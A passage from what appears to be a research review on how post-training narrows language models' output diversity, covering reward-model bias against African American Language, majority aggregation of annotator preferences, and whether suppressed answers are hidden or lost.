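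Suppression can also make a model produce nonsense. *ReLearn* (2025) examined models trained only to forget certain facts. In Llama 2, continued penalties lowered the probability of one likely token after another until the probability was spread over random tokens. This would look like a gain in variety if variety were measured by entropy.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies penalizes an opinion. A direct test would train a model against its own most common opinion and count which opinions replace it:

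1. Researchers choose questions for which surveys record the public's views, sample several hundred answers to each from the model, and have people sort the answers by position.
2. They train the model to make its most common position less likely. The penalized answers should have the same mix of lengths and formats as the others, so that the penalty falls on the opinion and not the style.
3. They train further copies with examples of other positions added, because Wang and colleagues found that a penalty's role changes when training also raises some answers. In one version the penalized position stays fixed, and in another it is whichever position is currently most common.
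4. They sample the model again and count each position, along with refusals and incoherent answers.

Suppose the original model recommends expanding car-free streets with exemptions in 90 percent of its answers, broad expansion in 9 percent and keeping current access in 1 percent. Training then reduces the share recommending exemptions to 45 percent. If the other two positions grew in proportion, broad expansion would reach 49.5 percent and current access 5.5 percent. If current access ended up below 5.5 percent, that would support the view that the second most common answer replaces the suppressed one. A figure above 5.5 percent would mean that rare positions gained more than their proportional share.

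In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim (2026) separate how much probability an option loses from where that probability goes. Their options are categories of bank customers' requests, grouped by purpose, rather than viewpoints. They train a model to forget some categories and compare it with one that never saw examples of them. Unlearning methods that suppressed the categories about equally could still differ markedly in how closely the resulting models matched the comparison model.

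Their results also show that the list of options affects the measurement. The comparison model still chose the right category for 21 to 32 percent of the requests whose examples it had never seen, because it could infer the answer from the category names. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes, it got none right. A questionnaire that names every position could make a model seem to express opinions it would not offer unprompted, so the experiment should include open questions.

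The requested format can also affect which answer a model gives. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), Parikh identified 144 cases in which a model regularly gave an answer other than the most common one. In 29 percent of these cases, asking for the reply in JSON, a format that software can read, made the model revert to the most common answer. An opinion that emerged after training could disappear in the same way.

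*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) comes closest to measuring what replaces a suppressed answer, since it compares a model's numerical answers to nine political questions before and after fine-tuning. The original model put over 95 percent of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, and the fine-tuned models' answers were more spread out. But the training was about sports teams and did not penalize any opinion. A wider spread of numbers also did not always mean a wider range of views. One fine-tuned model gave gay marriage the lowest rating, 1, but when asked to elaborate, it replied that "Marriage equality is a basic human right".

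## Whether dialect and minority views are the answers marked as bad

The three views also differ on which answers training penalizes. A penalty that falls equally on all fresh samples has no average effect, so dialect and minority opinions become systematically less common only if judges reject them more often than other answers. Several studies have measured such a skew in judges' scores, but hardly any have checked whether, after training, the model used less dialect or expressed a narrower range of opinions.

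### How reward models score African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of texts with the same meaning. One text in each pair was in White Mainstream English, their term for Standard American English. The other was in African American Language (AAL), which many Black people in the United States and Canada speak and other researchers call African American English.

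They made most of the pairs by machine. They began with RewardBench, a benchmark in which every prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. Removing the programming examples left 1,843 items. A program then rewrote each prompt and answer using ten rules of AAL grammar and ten rules for spelling words as AAL speakers pronounce them. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" They also took 2,365 pairs from earlier research in which people had written both versions. Most of these were tweets, and none had a prompt.

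Mire and colleagues first checked whether the reward models still scored the preferred answer above the rejected one after the rewriting. Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant in 12. For the PIN question, one model scored a refusal higher in Mainstream English but scored the reply that revealed the PIN higher in AAL.

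Such errors make the scores for AAL less reliable, but not necessarily lower. The table shows the direct comparisons, counting only statistically significant differences.

| Comparison | Texts | Models scoring Mainstream English higher | Models scoring AAL higher | Size of difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both varieties | Machine-converted | 17 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
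| Same text in both varieties | Written by people | 6 | 9 | up to 0.34 for Mainstream, up to 0.65 for AAL |
| Answers to a prompt in AAL | Machine-converted | 17 | 0 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Answers to a prompt in Mainstream English | Machine-converted | 17 | 0 | 0.39 to 0.96 |

If the score differences follow a bell curve and the table reports them in standard deviations of the differences, the range in the first row means the Mainstream version scored higher in about 67 to 85 percent of pairs. The last two rows show that the reward models scored a reply in the user's own variety higher only when the user wrote Mainstream English. Training that relied on these scores would steer a user who wrote in AAL toward Mainstream English.

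On the human-written pairs, however, more models favored AAL than Mainstream English. One possible reason is that the converted text was awkward. In earlier research, AAL speakers rated the output of the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalized clumsy writing as well as dialect. The human-written result may be unreliable too, because tweets without prompts are unlike anything a reward model normally scores. The bias is clear for converted answers, but it remains uncertain whether it extends to AAL as people write it.

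### Later tests, other languages and AI judges

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less consistent bias in ten reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in Standard American English and once in AAL. The scores differed significantly in eight models, but the direction depended on the task. Answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the problem was in Standard English, and answers to logic and planning problems scored higher when it was in AAL. No difference was larger than a quarter of a standard deviation.

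In this test, only the question was in dialect. DPO and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so if a reward model scores every answer to an AAL prompt slightly lower, no answer becomes more likely to be rejected. Elle's result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that answers in AAL score lower. In a second experiment, single tokens served as the answer, and those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than those found only in Standard English texts, such as "regardless". The low scores for converted AAL therefore probably don't come from individual words.

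Developers also use general language models as judges. *From a River in Gilead* tested ten such models by giving them text in several varieties and measuring the probability the models gave to positive and negative adjectives relevant to housing decisions.

In that study, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), AAL and Nigerian Pidgin fared worse than Standard American English in every model. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), a study of Arabic dialects, reviews similar findings for Bavarian and Alemannic German. These tests measure what a model associates with a dialect, not how it grades an answer.

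Research on grading has looked more at whole languages than at dialects. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that AI judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data and may favor text they find easy to predict. Favoring predictable text would count against AAL even if a judge associated nothing bad with its speakers. Elle measured how well nine language models predicted matched texts. All nine did worse on AAL, by an average of 0.56 nats per token, which makes each token about 43 percent less probable. Typicality bias in human annotators would also count against AAL.

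### What training does to dialect

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) reported in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that post-training created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries, although it improved performance in several languages.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, come closer to identifying which training stage is responsible. They wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and in several other varieties, and gave them to ten families of open models after each training stage. They then calculated a convergence ratio, which is 0 if a model replies in the same English to everyone and 1 if its replies differ as much as the requests do. They left out phrases copied from the request when calculating it.

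In OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after DPO, and was 0.060 after reinforcement learning. The ratio for AAL was only 0.022 in the base model and close to zero after supervised fine-tuning, so there was almost no AAL left to remove by the time of DPO, the first stage with an explicit penalty. When a user asked for a reply in AAL, the version trained with DPO still used AAL features at 57 percent of the rate in authentic text.

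Kou and colleagues also looked for a bias in the DPO stage that would not be visible in the replies. They took two replies that differed only in dialect features and measured how much DPO changed the probability of each. In nine of the ten families, DPO favored the AAL reply less when the user wrote in AAL than when the user wrote in Standard English. British and Australian spelling mostly had no such disadvantage. The average contrast between these spellings and two stigmatized varieties, AAL and Singlish, was 0.020 nats per token, or about a sevenfold difference in odds over a 100-token reply.

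This result needs some caution because Kou and colleagues chose the test after registering their plan, and their planned test gave a clear result in only two families. The comparison is also of spelling with grammar and vocabulary, so social prestige may not be the cause. Supervised fine-tuning showed the same contrast. Less than 1 percent of the prompts in two of the preference datasets contained recognizable dialect, so few pairs could have taught the bias directly.

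The same researchers ran the experiment that comes nearest to an own-output penalty on a typical form of English. They trained OLMo-2-1B with DPO on these kinds of pairs:

- For a user who writes in dialect, a version of the model's own reply in that dialect beats the original Standard English reply.
- For the same user, the moderate version beats one with dialect features in every sentence.
- For a user who writes Standard English, the original reply beats the exaggerated dialect version.

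Pairs of the first kind penalize the model's usual answer. When all three kinds together made up a third of the training data, the convergence ratio rose by 0.173 on dialect features not used in training, and the model did not use measurably more dialect with Standard English users. Supervised fine-tuning on the dialect replies, without rejected answers, had no effect in the one run the researchers tried. The contrast with a rejected answer helped bring dialect back because the pairs marked the standard reply as the bad one.

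The recipe is fragile, however. Removing the third kind of pair eliminated nearly all the gain, which is hard to explain. The trained model still used some dialect when a user explicitly asked for Standard English, and the gain on Qwen3-8B was only 0.017. Rewarding dialect features directly can also fail. In *DiaLLM* (2026), GRPO training on a reward for them earned the highest reward of the methods compared, but the Llama and Qwen models trained this way produced the fewest recognizable dialect markers.

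These studies show that some reward models give lower scores to text converted to AAL, and that post-trained models reply to AAL users in Standard English. It is an inference that the lower scores cause the Standard English replies. To test it, researchers would have to train one copy of a model with a biased reward model and another with a corrected one, then compare the dialect of the two copies' replies.

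Other causes are also plausible. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Gururangan and colleagues, who found that automated quality filters disproportionately remove non-standard writing from pretraining data. Supervised fine-tuning on standard replies then reduces what remains.

An on-policy penalty also acts only on dialect that the model still writes. If a judge rejects a dialect form somewhat more often than the standard one, small training steps take about twice as long to reduce the form's share from 2 percent to 1 percent as from 4 percent to 2 percent, because the form appears less and less often. Training on fixed pairs does not slow down in this way, and repeated rounds of selection may not either. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove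 for a simplified statistical model that variety shrinks to zero if each round keeps only the outputs closest to a narrow target. They study the selection of synthetic training data, so the result is only an analogy for dialect.

### Clichés that may be ordinary English elsewhere

A penalty on overused phrases could affect regional English in a different way, if a phrase that seems like a chatbot cliché is ordinary in some countries. The best-known example is "delve". A 2024 article in *The Guardian* claimed that the word was much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that ChatGPT had learned it from African workers who helped train it.

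Two checks of large text collections give this little support. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific abstracts and found no sign that they were especially common in any variety of English. But their samples had only about a million words for most varieties, too few to measure reliably how common a rare word is. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, used a much more suitable collection of online news, in which "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words before ChatGPT. The phrase was most frequent in places such as Malaysia, India and Hong Kong, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top.

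There is some primary evidence that a supposed machine cliché is more common in some varieties of English, but not in the variety named in the popular story. The collection also includes news from after ChatGPT's release, so AI-written articles may account for part of the regional difference. Whether the difference affects a penalty depends on how overused a word must be to be penalized. At the top of a list like Paech and colleagues', where a model uses a name such as "Elara" tens of thousands of times as often as people do, a regional difference of two or three times would hardly matter. It could matter near the bottom of a long list if the human text used for comparison were mostly American.

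People may apply a similar penalty without a list. In a small online experiment, Juzek and Ward found signs that participants had become wary of abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. If annotators react this way when comparing answers, answers by people who normally use the word would lose some comparisons for no good reason.

AI-writing detectors have already made a related mistake. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English-test essays from a Chinese forum and on essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the test essays as AI-written, according to the figures in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), but almost none of the American ones. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had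 unusually low perplexity, meaning that their wording was easy for a language model to predict. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

This suggests that the two kinds of penalty could harm different speakers. Language models find AAL hard to predict, so a judge that favors predictable text puts it at a disadvantage, while a penalty on the model's most typical wording would mostly spare it. The plain English of many second-language writers is easy to predict, so the penalty on typical wording is the greater risk for them. Neither prediction has been tested in training. None of these researchers trained a model against a list of clichés and then measured its Malaysian, Indian or second-language English.

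### How pooled judgments turn a majority into near-unanimity

An opinion can lose comparisons even if the annotators aren't prejudiced against it. Suppose that, in a debate over car-free streets, 20 percent of people rank keeping current access first and everyone else ranks it last. If each annotator picks the answer they prefer, keeping current access loses 80 percent of its comparisons. The average rejection rate is 50 percent, since exactly one answer loses each comparison. Penalizing losing answers would therefore make the model less likely to express this position, even if every annotator considered it reasonable.

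A standard reward model summarizes such votes in a single score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under ideal conditions, the model ranks answers by their Borda score, a voting-theory measure of how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking favors answers that most people find acceptable over divisive ones, however strongly the supporters of the divisive answers feel.

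Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show mathematically in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model trained on a mixed population learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. They tested this on two groups of users, simulated by GPT-4, who preferred different kinds of answers. The table shows how often the reward model picked the answer each group preferred.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
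|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

An accuracy below 50 percent means the reward model usually marked the minority's preferred answer as worse. This happened even when the minority was a third of the users. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80 percent of the preferences were for positive reviews and 20 percent for short ones. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote very positive reviews but did not follow the request for brevity. Both experiments concern answer style, so they demonstrate the averaging but not the loss of an opinion.

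Two further steps can increase the majority's advantage. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often have several people judge each pair and keep only the majority verdict. Training then magnifies the resulting reward gap Δ by the exp(Δ/β) rule. In the table, 20 percent of people prefer current access to expansion, and the reference model gives the two answers equally often. The last three columns show the current-access answer's share of the training target.

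| Source of each label | Comparisons that current access loses | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 20% | 5.9% | 0.39% |
| Majority of five people | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0.38% | 0.0014% |

With five people per label and β = 0.25, an opinion that one person in five holds would appear about once in 70,000 answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the limiting case, in which training maximizes reward with no KL penalty or other restraint and the model expresses only the majority opinion. Pooling people's judgments causes the harm here, whether or not training penalizes the rejected answers.

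Existing reward models seem to represent some groups poorly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the models' scores on controversial topics with the opinions of demographic groups and found poor agreement for several groups. Prompting a reward model to adopt a group's perspective was not enough to correct this.

### Views that never reach the judges

Annotators can choose a minority position only if it is among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how often minority positions appear among those answers. They measured the values that answers expressed, which most of the experiments on penalties did not.

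The survey covered 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that researchers use to compare values across countries. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. The four options were an answer from each end of the dimension, a balanced answer and a standard reply from Llama 3.3 70B.

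People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to classify the values in their replies. In English, almost all of the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41 percent of the people. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 percent of the time, so some classifications are wrong, but the pattern held across all 21 models.

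Researchers usually collect preferences by drawing several answers from a model independently and asking people to pick one. Only 15 percent of sets of four answers drawn this way included any answer that expressed traditional values, and 30 percent included any that expressed survival values. A model that gives traditional answers 4 percent of the time would produce the 15 percent figure. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, did not reliably help. Most sets therefore contain several versions of the same position, and annotators can show which version they like but not whether they would have preferred another position.

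Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to appear in it. They did this by prompting one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". Coverage of traditional values rose from 15 to 60 percent, and coverage of survival values from 30 to 53 percent.

The researchers also tested whether the new sets of answers made it easier to train a model toward particular values. GPT-4o chose the answers that best fit those values, and they trained two Llama models on its choices with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO. With independently drawn answers, even from 21 different models, the trained model beat the original in about half of the comparisons, close to chance. With negatively correlated answers from a single model, it won about 70 to 90 percent. GPT-4o both chose the training answers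 and scored the results, so these rates may be too high, but the comparison between sampling methods is fair because both used the same judge.

Better sampling alone would not protect a minority view from a penalty. Annotators can prefer or reject a view only if it appears among the candidate answers. Once it appears regularly, most annotators will regularly reject it, and a reward model trained on their pooled judgments will learn to score it low. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by training toward one set of values at a time.

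Their public dataset, Community Alignment, records which annotator made each choice, so developers don't have to pool the judgments. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66 percent of the comparisons are not in English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and one standard Llama reply. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. For those prompts, researchers could sort the answers by viewpoint and calculate how often each group of annotators rejects each view, which would show directly whether minority opinions lose more often.

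## Whether valid answers are lost, hidden, or were errors

When training makes a model's answers less varied, some of the missing answers may have been wrong, and losing them does no harm. Others may have been valid, and the model might still give them if asked differently, or it might have lost the ability to give them. Penalizing typical answers can lead the model to give other answers only if it can still produce them.

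### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety each training stage removes. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the base model. The others had followed one of three routes from it:

- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
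- The Instruct models answer directly. Their supervised fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. DPO and reinforcement learning followed here too.
- The RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries, programs and mathematics to stories and questions on contested topics. The researchers measured variety in four ways:

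- the range of word sequences;
- the average distance in meaning between two answers, calculated from text vectors;
- how far the answers contradict one another, according to a classifier;
- the effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all sixteen are the same and 16 if they are unrelated.

The table shows how the distance in meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

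| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest loss on both routes that include it, as it did for one-word answers in Parikh's census. So a model can lose most of its variety without any explicit penalty on its answers. The Instruct figure is smaller because the wider data restored some of the variety the Think stage had removed. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the number of sources matters, since two related teachers write in similar ways. That is plausible, but the routes also differ in starting point and in whether the examples contain reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

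Variety hardly fell in RL-Zero, whose training penalizes the model's own below-average answers without a KL penalty. This is poor evidence that a more effective penalty would also preserve variety, because the training barely changed the model's accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models solved between 49 and 61 percent on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the Think model.

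DPO's effect is larger than it looks in the table. After supervised fine-tuning, the Instruct model had 62 percent of its original variety left, so DPO removed more than a third of what remained. In the Think model it removed about a tenth, and on three mathematics and programming tasks it slightly increased variety. Karouzos and colleagues think the Think model had little variety left to lose. The same reasoning may explain why reinforcement learning increased variety in one route and reduced it in the other. Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs contain only other models' answers, so the DPO result concerns negative learning in general rather than suppression of a model's own answers. The preferred answers were also gaining probability at the same time.

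On story prompts, the Think model's answers varied more in wording than the base model's but less in meaning. The measure of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### How much of the loss was errors

A base model makes many different mistakes, so training that removes them will reduce variety even if the model keeps every correct answer. On six tasks where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers by measuring the distance among all sixteen answers and then among only the correct ones.

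Suppose training lowers the distance among all answers from 0.30 to 0.10, and the distance among correct answers from 0.22 to 0.10. The first distance fell by 0.20 and the second by 0.12, so 60 percent of the loss is narrowing among correct answers. The rest comes from the disappearance of errors. The measured shares were:

| Task | Share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
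| IFEval (instructions with a checkable format) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programs) | under 10% |

Most of the loss on the two programming tasks was therefore harmless, while most of the loss on the other tasks was not. The narrowing on GSM8K was also small, since correct solutions varied little to begin with. The base model got about half of its sixteen answers right, and these amounted to 1.7 effectively different answers. The Think and Instruct models got about fifteen right, which amounted to between 1.3 and 1.6.

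Nobody can make this calculation for opinions, but variety fell most on tasks that Karouzos and colleagues describe as value-laden. The Think model lost 78 percent of the base model's variety on PRISM, which includes contested topics, and 79 percent on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

TruthfulQA differs from the others in that group because its questions have true answers, so a model should converge on them. The models did converge, but often on the misconception. Choosing the most frequent of the sixteen answers was less accurate than using a single answer built from the model's most likely tokens.

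PRISM is more relevant to viewpoints, but its results are hard to interpret. The Think model's answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, while the Instruct model's no longer did. Contradictions could come from different positions or from confusion. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which perspectives disappeared.

### Random variation and different people

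A model whose answers vary a lot may still not represent different people. If a simulated voter's answer changes at random each time, two answers from one voter will differ as much as answers from two voters. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used this comparison in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* to test five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, with only one model in each pair trained on human or AI preferences.

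In their first task, the models played 150 people, described by race, gender, home town, age and occupation, and named the color each person associated with each of 199 words. Every simulated person answered twice. For each word, the researchers calculated the average over people of

|D_within − D_between| / √2,

where D_within is the distance between one person's two colors and D_between is the average distance between different people's colors. The score is near zero if everyone draws from the same distribution, however random that distribution is. Real people scored 15.8 on average, and no model came close. Preference training lowered the score by about 0.5, which is statistically clear but small beside the gap between people and every model.

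The second task asked which of two animals, or which of two American politicians, was more like a third. A statistical model estimated the probability that the group held more than one concept of the animal or politician. For people, the estimates were 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most of the language models scored lower than people, and preference training lowered the probability by a further 0.08. The language models also did not show people's greater disagreement about politicians. Murthy and colleagues speculate that this is because developers train models more heavily on political subjects, but they did not test this.

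These comparisons isolate the effect of preference training better than comparing a base model with a finished assistant does, though not completely. Starling had one more round of preference training than Openchat, the model it was compared with. Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct share only a base model, so differences in their supervised fine-tuning may also have contributed to the result. Some of the Gemma results went in the opposite direction. Every method of preference training in the study makes some answers more likely and others less likely.

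The results also count against treating entropy as a sign of pluralism. Raising the temperature improved the color score less than changing the prompt did, and putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question improved it more than describing a person did. In the second task, simulated people often disagreed with one another, but their disagreements rarely divided them into consistent groups the way real people's disagreements do.

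### Several views in one answer

Less variety between answers could be harmless if each answer presents more positions. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argued in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this had happened. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers to each question.

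On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's. Word overlap between two answers to the same question was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model. GPT-4 classified most of the base model's answers as either yes or no, while the chat model far more often presented both sides. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the model had lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism.

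To see whether training had removed anything useful, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of each base-model answer also appeared in the chat model's answer, and how helpful the base-model answer was. When the chat model's answer left out a lot, GPT-4 usually rated the base-model answer unhelpful. They found no evidence that training had systematically suppressed particular viewpoints on these questions.

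So the 78 percent fall on PRISM may not mean that viewpoints were lost. Sixteen answers that each present all three positions on car-free streets would be close together in meaning, and so would sixteen that all present the same one. Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between answers, not the number of positions in each, so their result fits both cases.

Longer answers may not make up for the whole loss. GPT-4 labeled an answer "both" if it gave the case for yes and for no, but many questions have a third position, such as expansion with exemptions. GPT-4 also rated helpfulness, and if it rates a minority opinion too low, the test counts losing that opinion as removing poor content.

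Majer and colleagues also found that a model can cover nearly every topic people raise without reproducing their range of perspectives. When Gemini 2.5 wrote book reviews in the role of different people, its reviews together touched on 98 percent of the topics in human reviews. The researchers then sorted whole reviews of each book into five types by their mix of topics. Human reviews covered 4.9 of the five types on average, while Gemini's covered 1.6.

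Lake and colleagues also gave the base model a prompt with instructions and three example replies. This alone raised the overlap in words from 0.17 to 0.23 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.24 on the open-ended ones, where the chat model reached 0.34. So between a third and a little over half of the increase appeared without any change to the model's weights, and therefore without any penalty. Part of that may come from longer replies, which have more chances to share words. Still, some of the narrowing seems to come simply from acting as an assistant.

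### Asking for the answers a model rarely gives

The most direct way to find out whether an answer is hidden or lost is to ask for it. Hou and Tang (2026) did this with puzzles in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, because they could list every valid solution in advance. In one type of puzzle, five items must each take a different value, and a list of exclusions leaves two, four or six possible arrangements. They gave each puzzle to six open models at least 32 times and told the models that any valid solution was acceptable.

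Every model strongly favored one solution, and different models often favored the same one. In puzzles with six solutions, the three main models gave their rarest solution only 4 to 10 percent of the time when all six were valid. When added facts ruled out the other five, the models found it 95 to 100 percent of the time.

This test can overstate how many solutions a model would consider, because the added facts leave only one right answer, and a model could find it without ever having considered it for the original puzzle. Hou and Tang also ran two tests that added no facts. When they asked for a different solution, four of the models had covered 56 to 75 percent of the possible solutions by their second reply. When they shuffled the facts and relabeled the values at random, the answers became more evenly spread by 28 to 43 percentage points, on a scale where 100 percent means all solutions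 are equally common. Telling the models to choose at random changed that score by no more than 3 points.

Shuffling works because the models behave as if they search in a fixed order. They seem to start with the item that has the fewest remaining options, try its values in the order listed, and stop at the first complete solution. On new puzzles where this rule and a search in order of the items' names predicted different answers, this rule matched the models' answers more often, by 26 to 45 percentage points. So some of the solutions are rare because of the prompt's layout, not because the models are unable to find them.

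The finding has limits even for puzzles. In a meeting-scheduling task, the models mostly chose the earliest time, and shuffling the prompt did not broaden their answers. None of the tasks involved opinions, and the study included no base models.

Verbalized sampling can also be used to find hidden answers. In the example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and a program then draws one according to those probabilities. Asking for a single joke would usually produce the most typical one.

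How much verbalized sampling helps depends on the alternative. It was part of the procedure that sharply reduced repeated names in Mozo Quesada and colleagues' stories. On Hou and Tang's symbolic puzzles, however, shuffling broadened the three main models' answers by 23 to 24 percentage points more than verbalized sampling did. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the possibilities under the plain request and 78 percent under the original verbalized-sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92 percent and 89 percent, respectively. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from requesting many answers together, and the stated probabilities may add little.

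### Describing opinions and sampling them

The stated probabilities are more useful when the aim is to match a population. In July 2026, Jang, Kim and Lee reported in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that a model may describe the distribution of opinions reasonably well and still fail to reproduce it in its own answers.

In the simplest test, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to write down the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Writing down the distribution is easy because the numbers are in the prompt, so the survey test is more informative.

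For that test, the researchers used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with five possible answers on a scale. In one condition, GPT-4o answered every question as 100 different people with specified demographic traits. In the other, it estimated the public's answers in a single call, without these descriptions. The researchers measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The error was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the single estimate. Verbalized sampling did about as well as the single estimate.

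GPT-4o also gave the same answer in all 50 repeats for 57 percent of the combinations of simulated person and question that the researchers tested. A real person with a firm opinion would do the same, so this consistency alone isn't a fault. But the simulated people's answers, taken together, were flawed because they did not resemble the public's, even when the researchers copied the traits of actual survey respondents.

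So the model has some information about minority opinions that its individual answers don't express, but this falls well short of pluralism. With an error of 0.22, the model still misplaces more than a fifth of the answers. A model that estimates that 20 percent of residents want to keep current access may also be unable to argue their case.

Changing the sampling settings can't bring these opinions out. GPT-4o's first choice sometimes led its second by more than 14 points in the logits. A user would have to set the temperature to about 17 to turn a gap that large into a 70–30 split, and the maximum is 2. Forbidding the most common answer didn't help much. The model chose 42 in 78 percent of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52 percent when told not to pick 42. Varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal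 description worked better, lowering the survey error from 0.46 to 0.36. This approach resembles Hou and Tang's shuffling but applies it to opinions.

Jang and colleagues also measured the problem at each stage of OLMo 2's training, using five target distributions stated in the prompt. The average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. DPO added about as much error as supervised fine-tuning, a larger share than in Olmo 3 Think. Since each stage builds on the one before, the figures don't show what DPO would have done on its own.

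But this failure can occur without a penalty. Mistral-7B-v0.3, which its developers describe as trained with supervised fine-tuning and without reinforcement learning from human feedback, went from 0.20 to 0.45. Not all further training causes the failure, since a version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further pretraining on code did slightly better than its base model.

### Training toward one side of a disagreement

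The puzzle and survey results suggest that valid answers are mostly hidden. The strongest evidence that a model can lose them comes from Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer's *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026). They trained models to favor one side of a disagreement about values and tested whether the models could still take the other side when told to.

The questions came from CDEval, which is based on the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural difference, such as collectivism versus individualism. Each question describes an everyday decision and offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a dimension. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each end of each dimension, which made twelve runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning with a reward model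 on Llama 3.1. They left all questions about work and family out of the training so they could test the models on new topics.

At intervals during training they asked three things about each test question:

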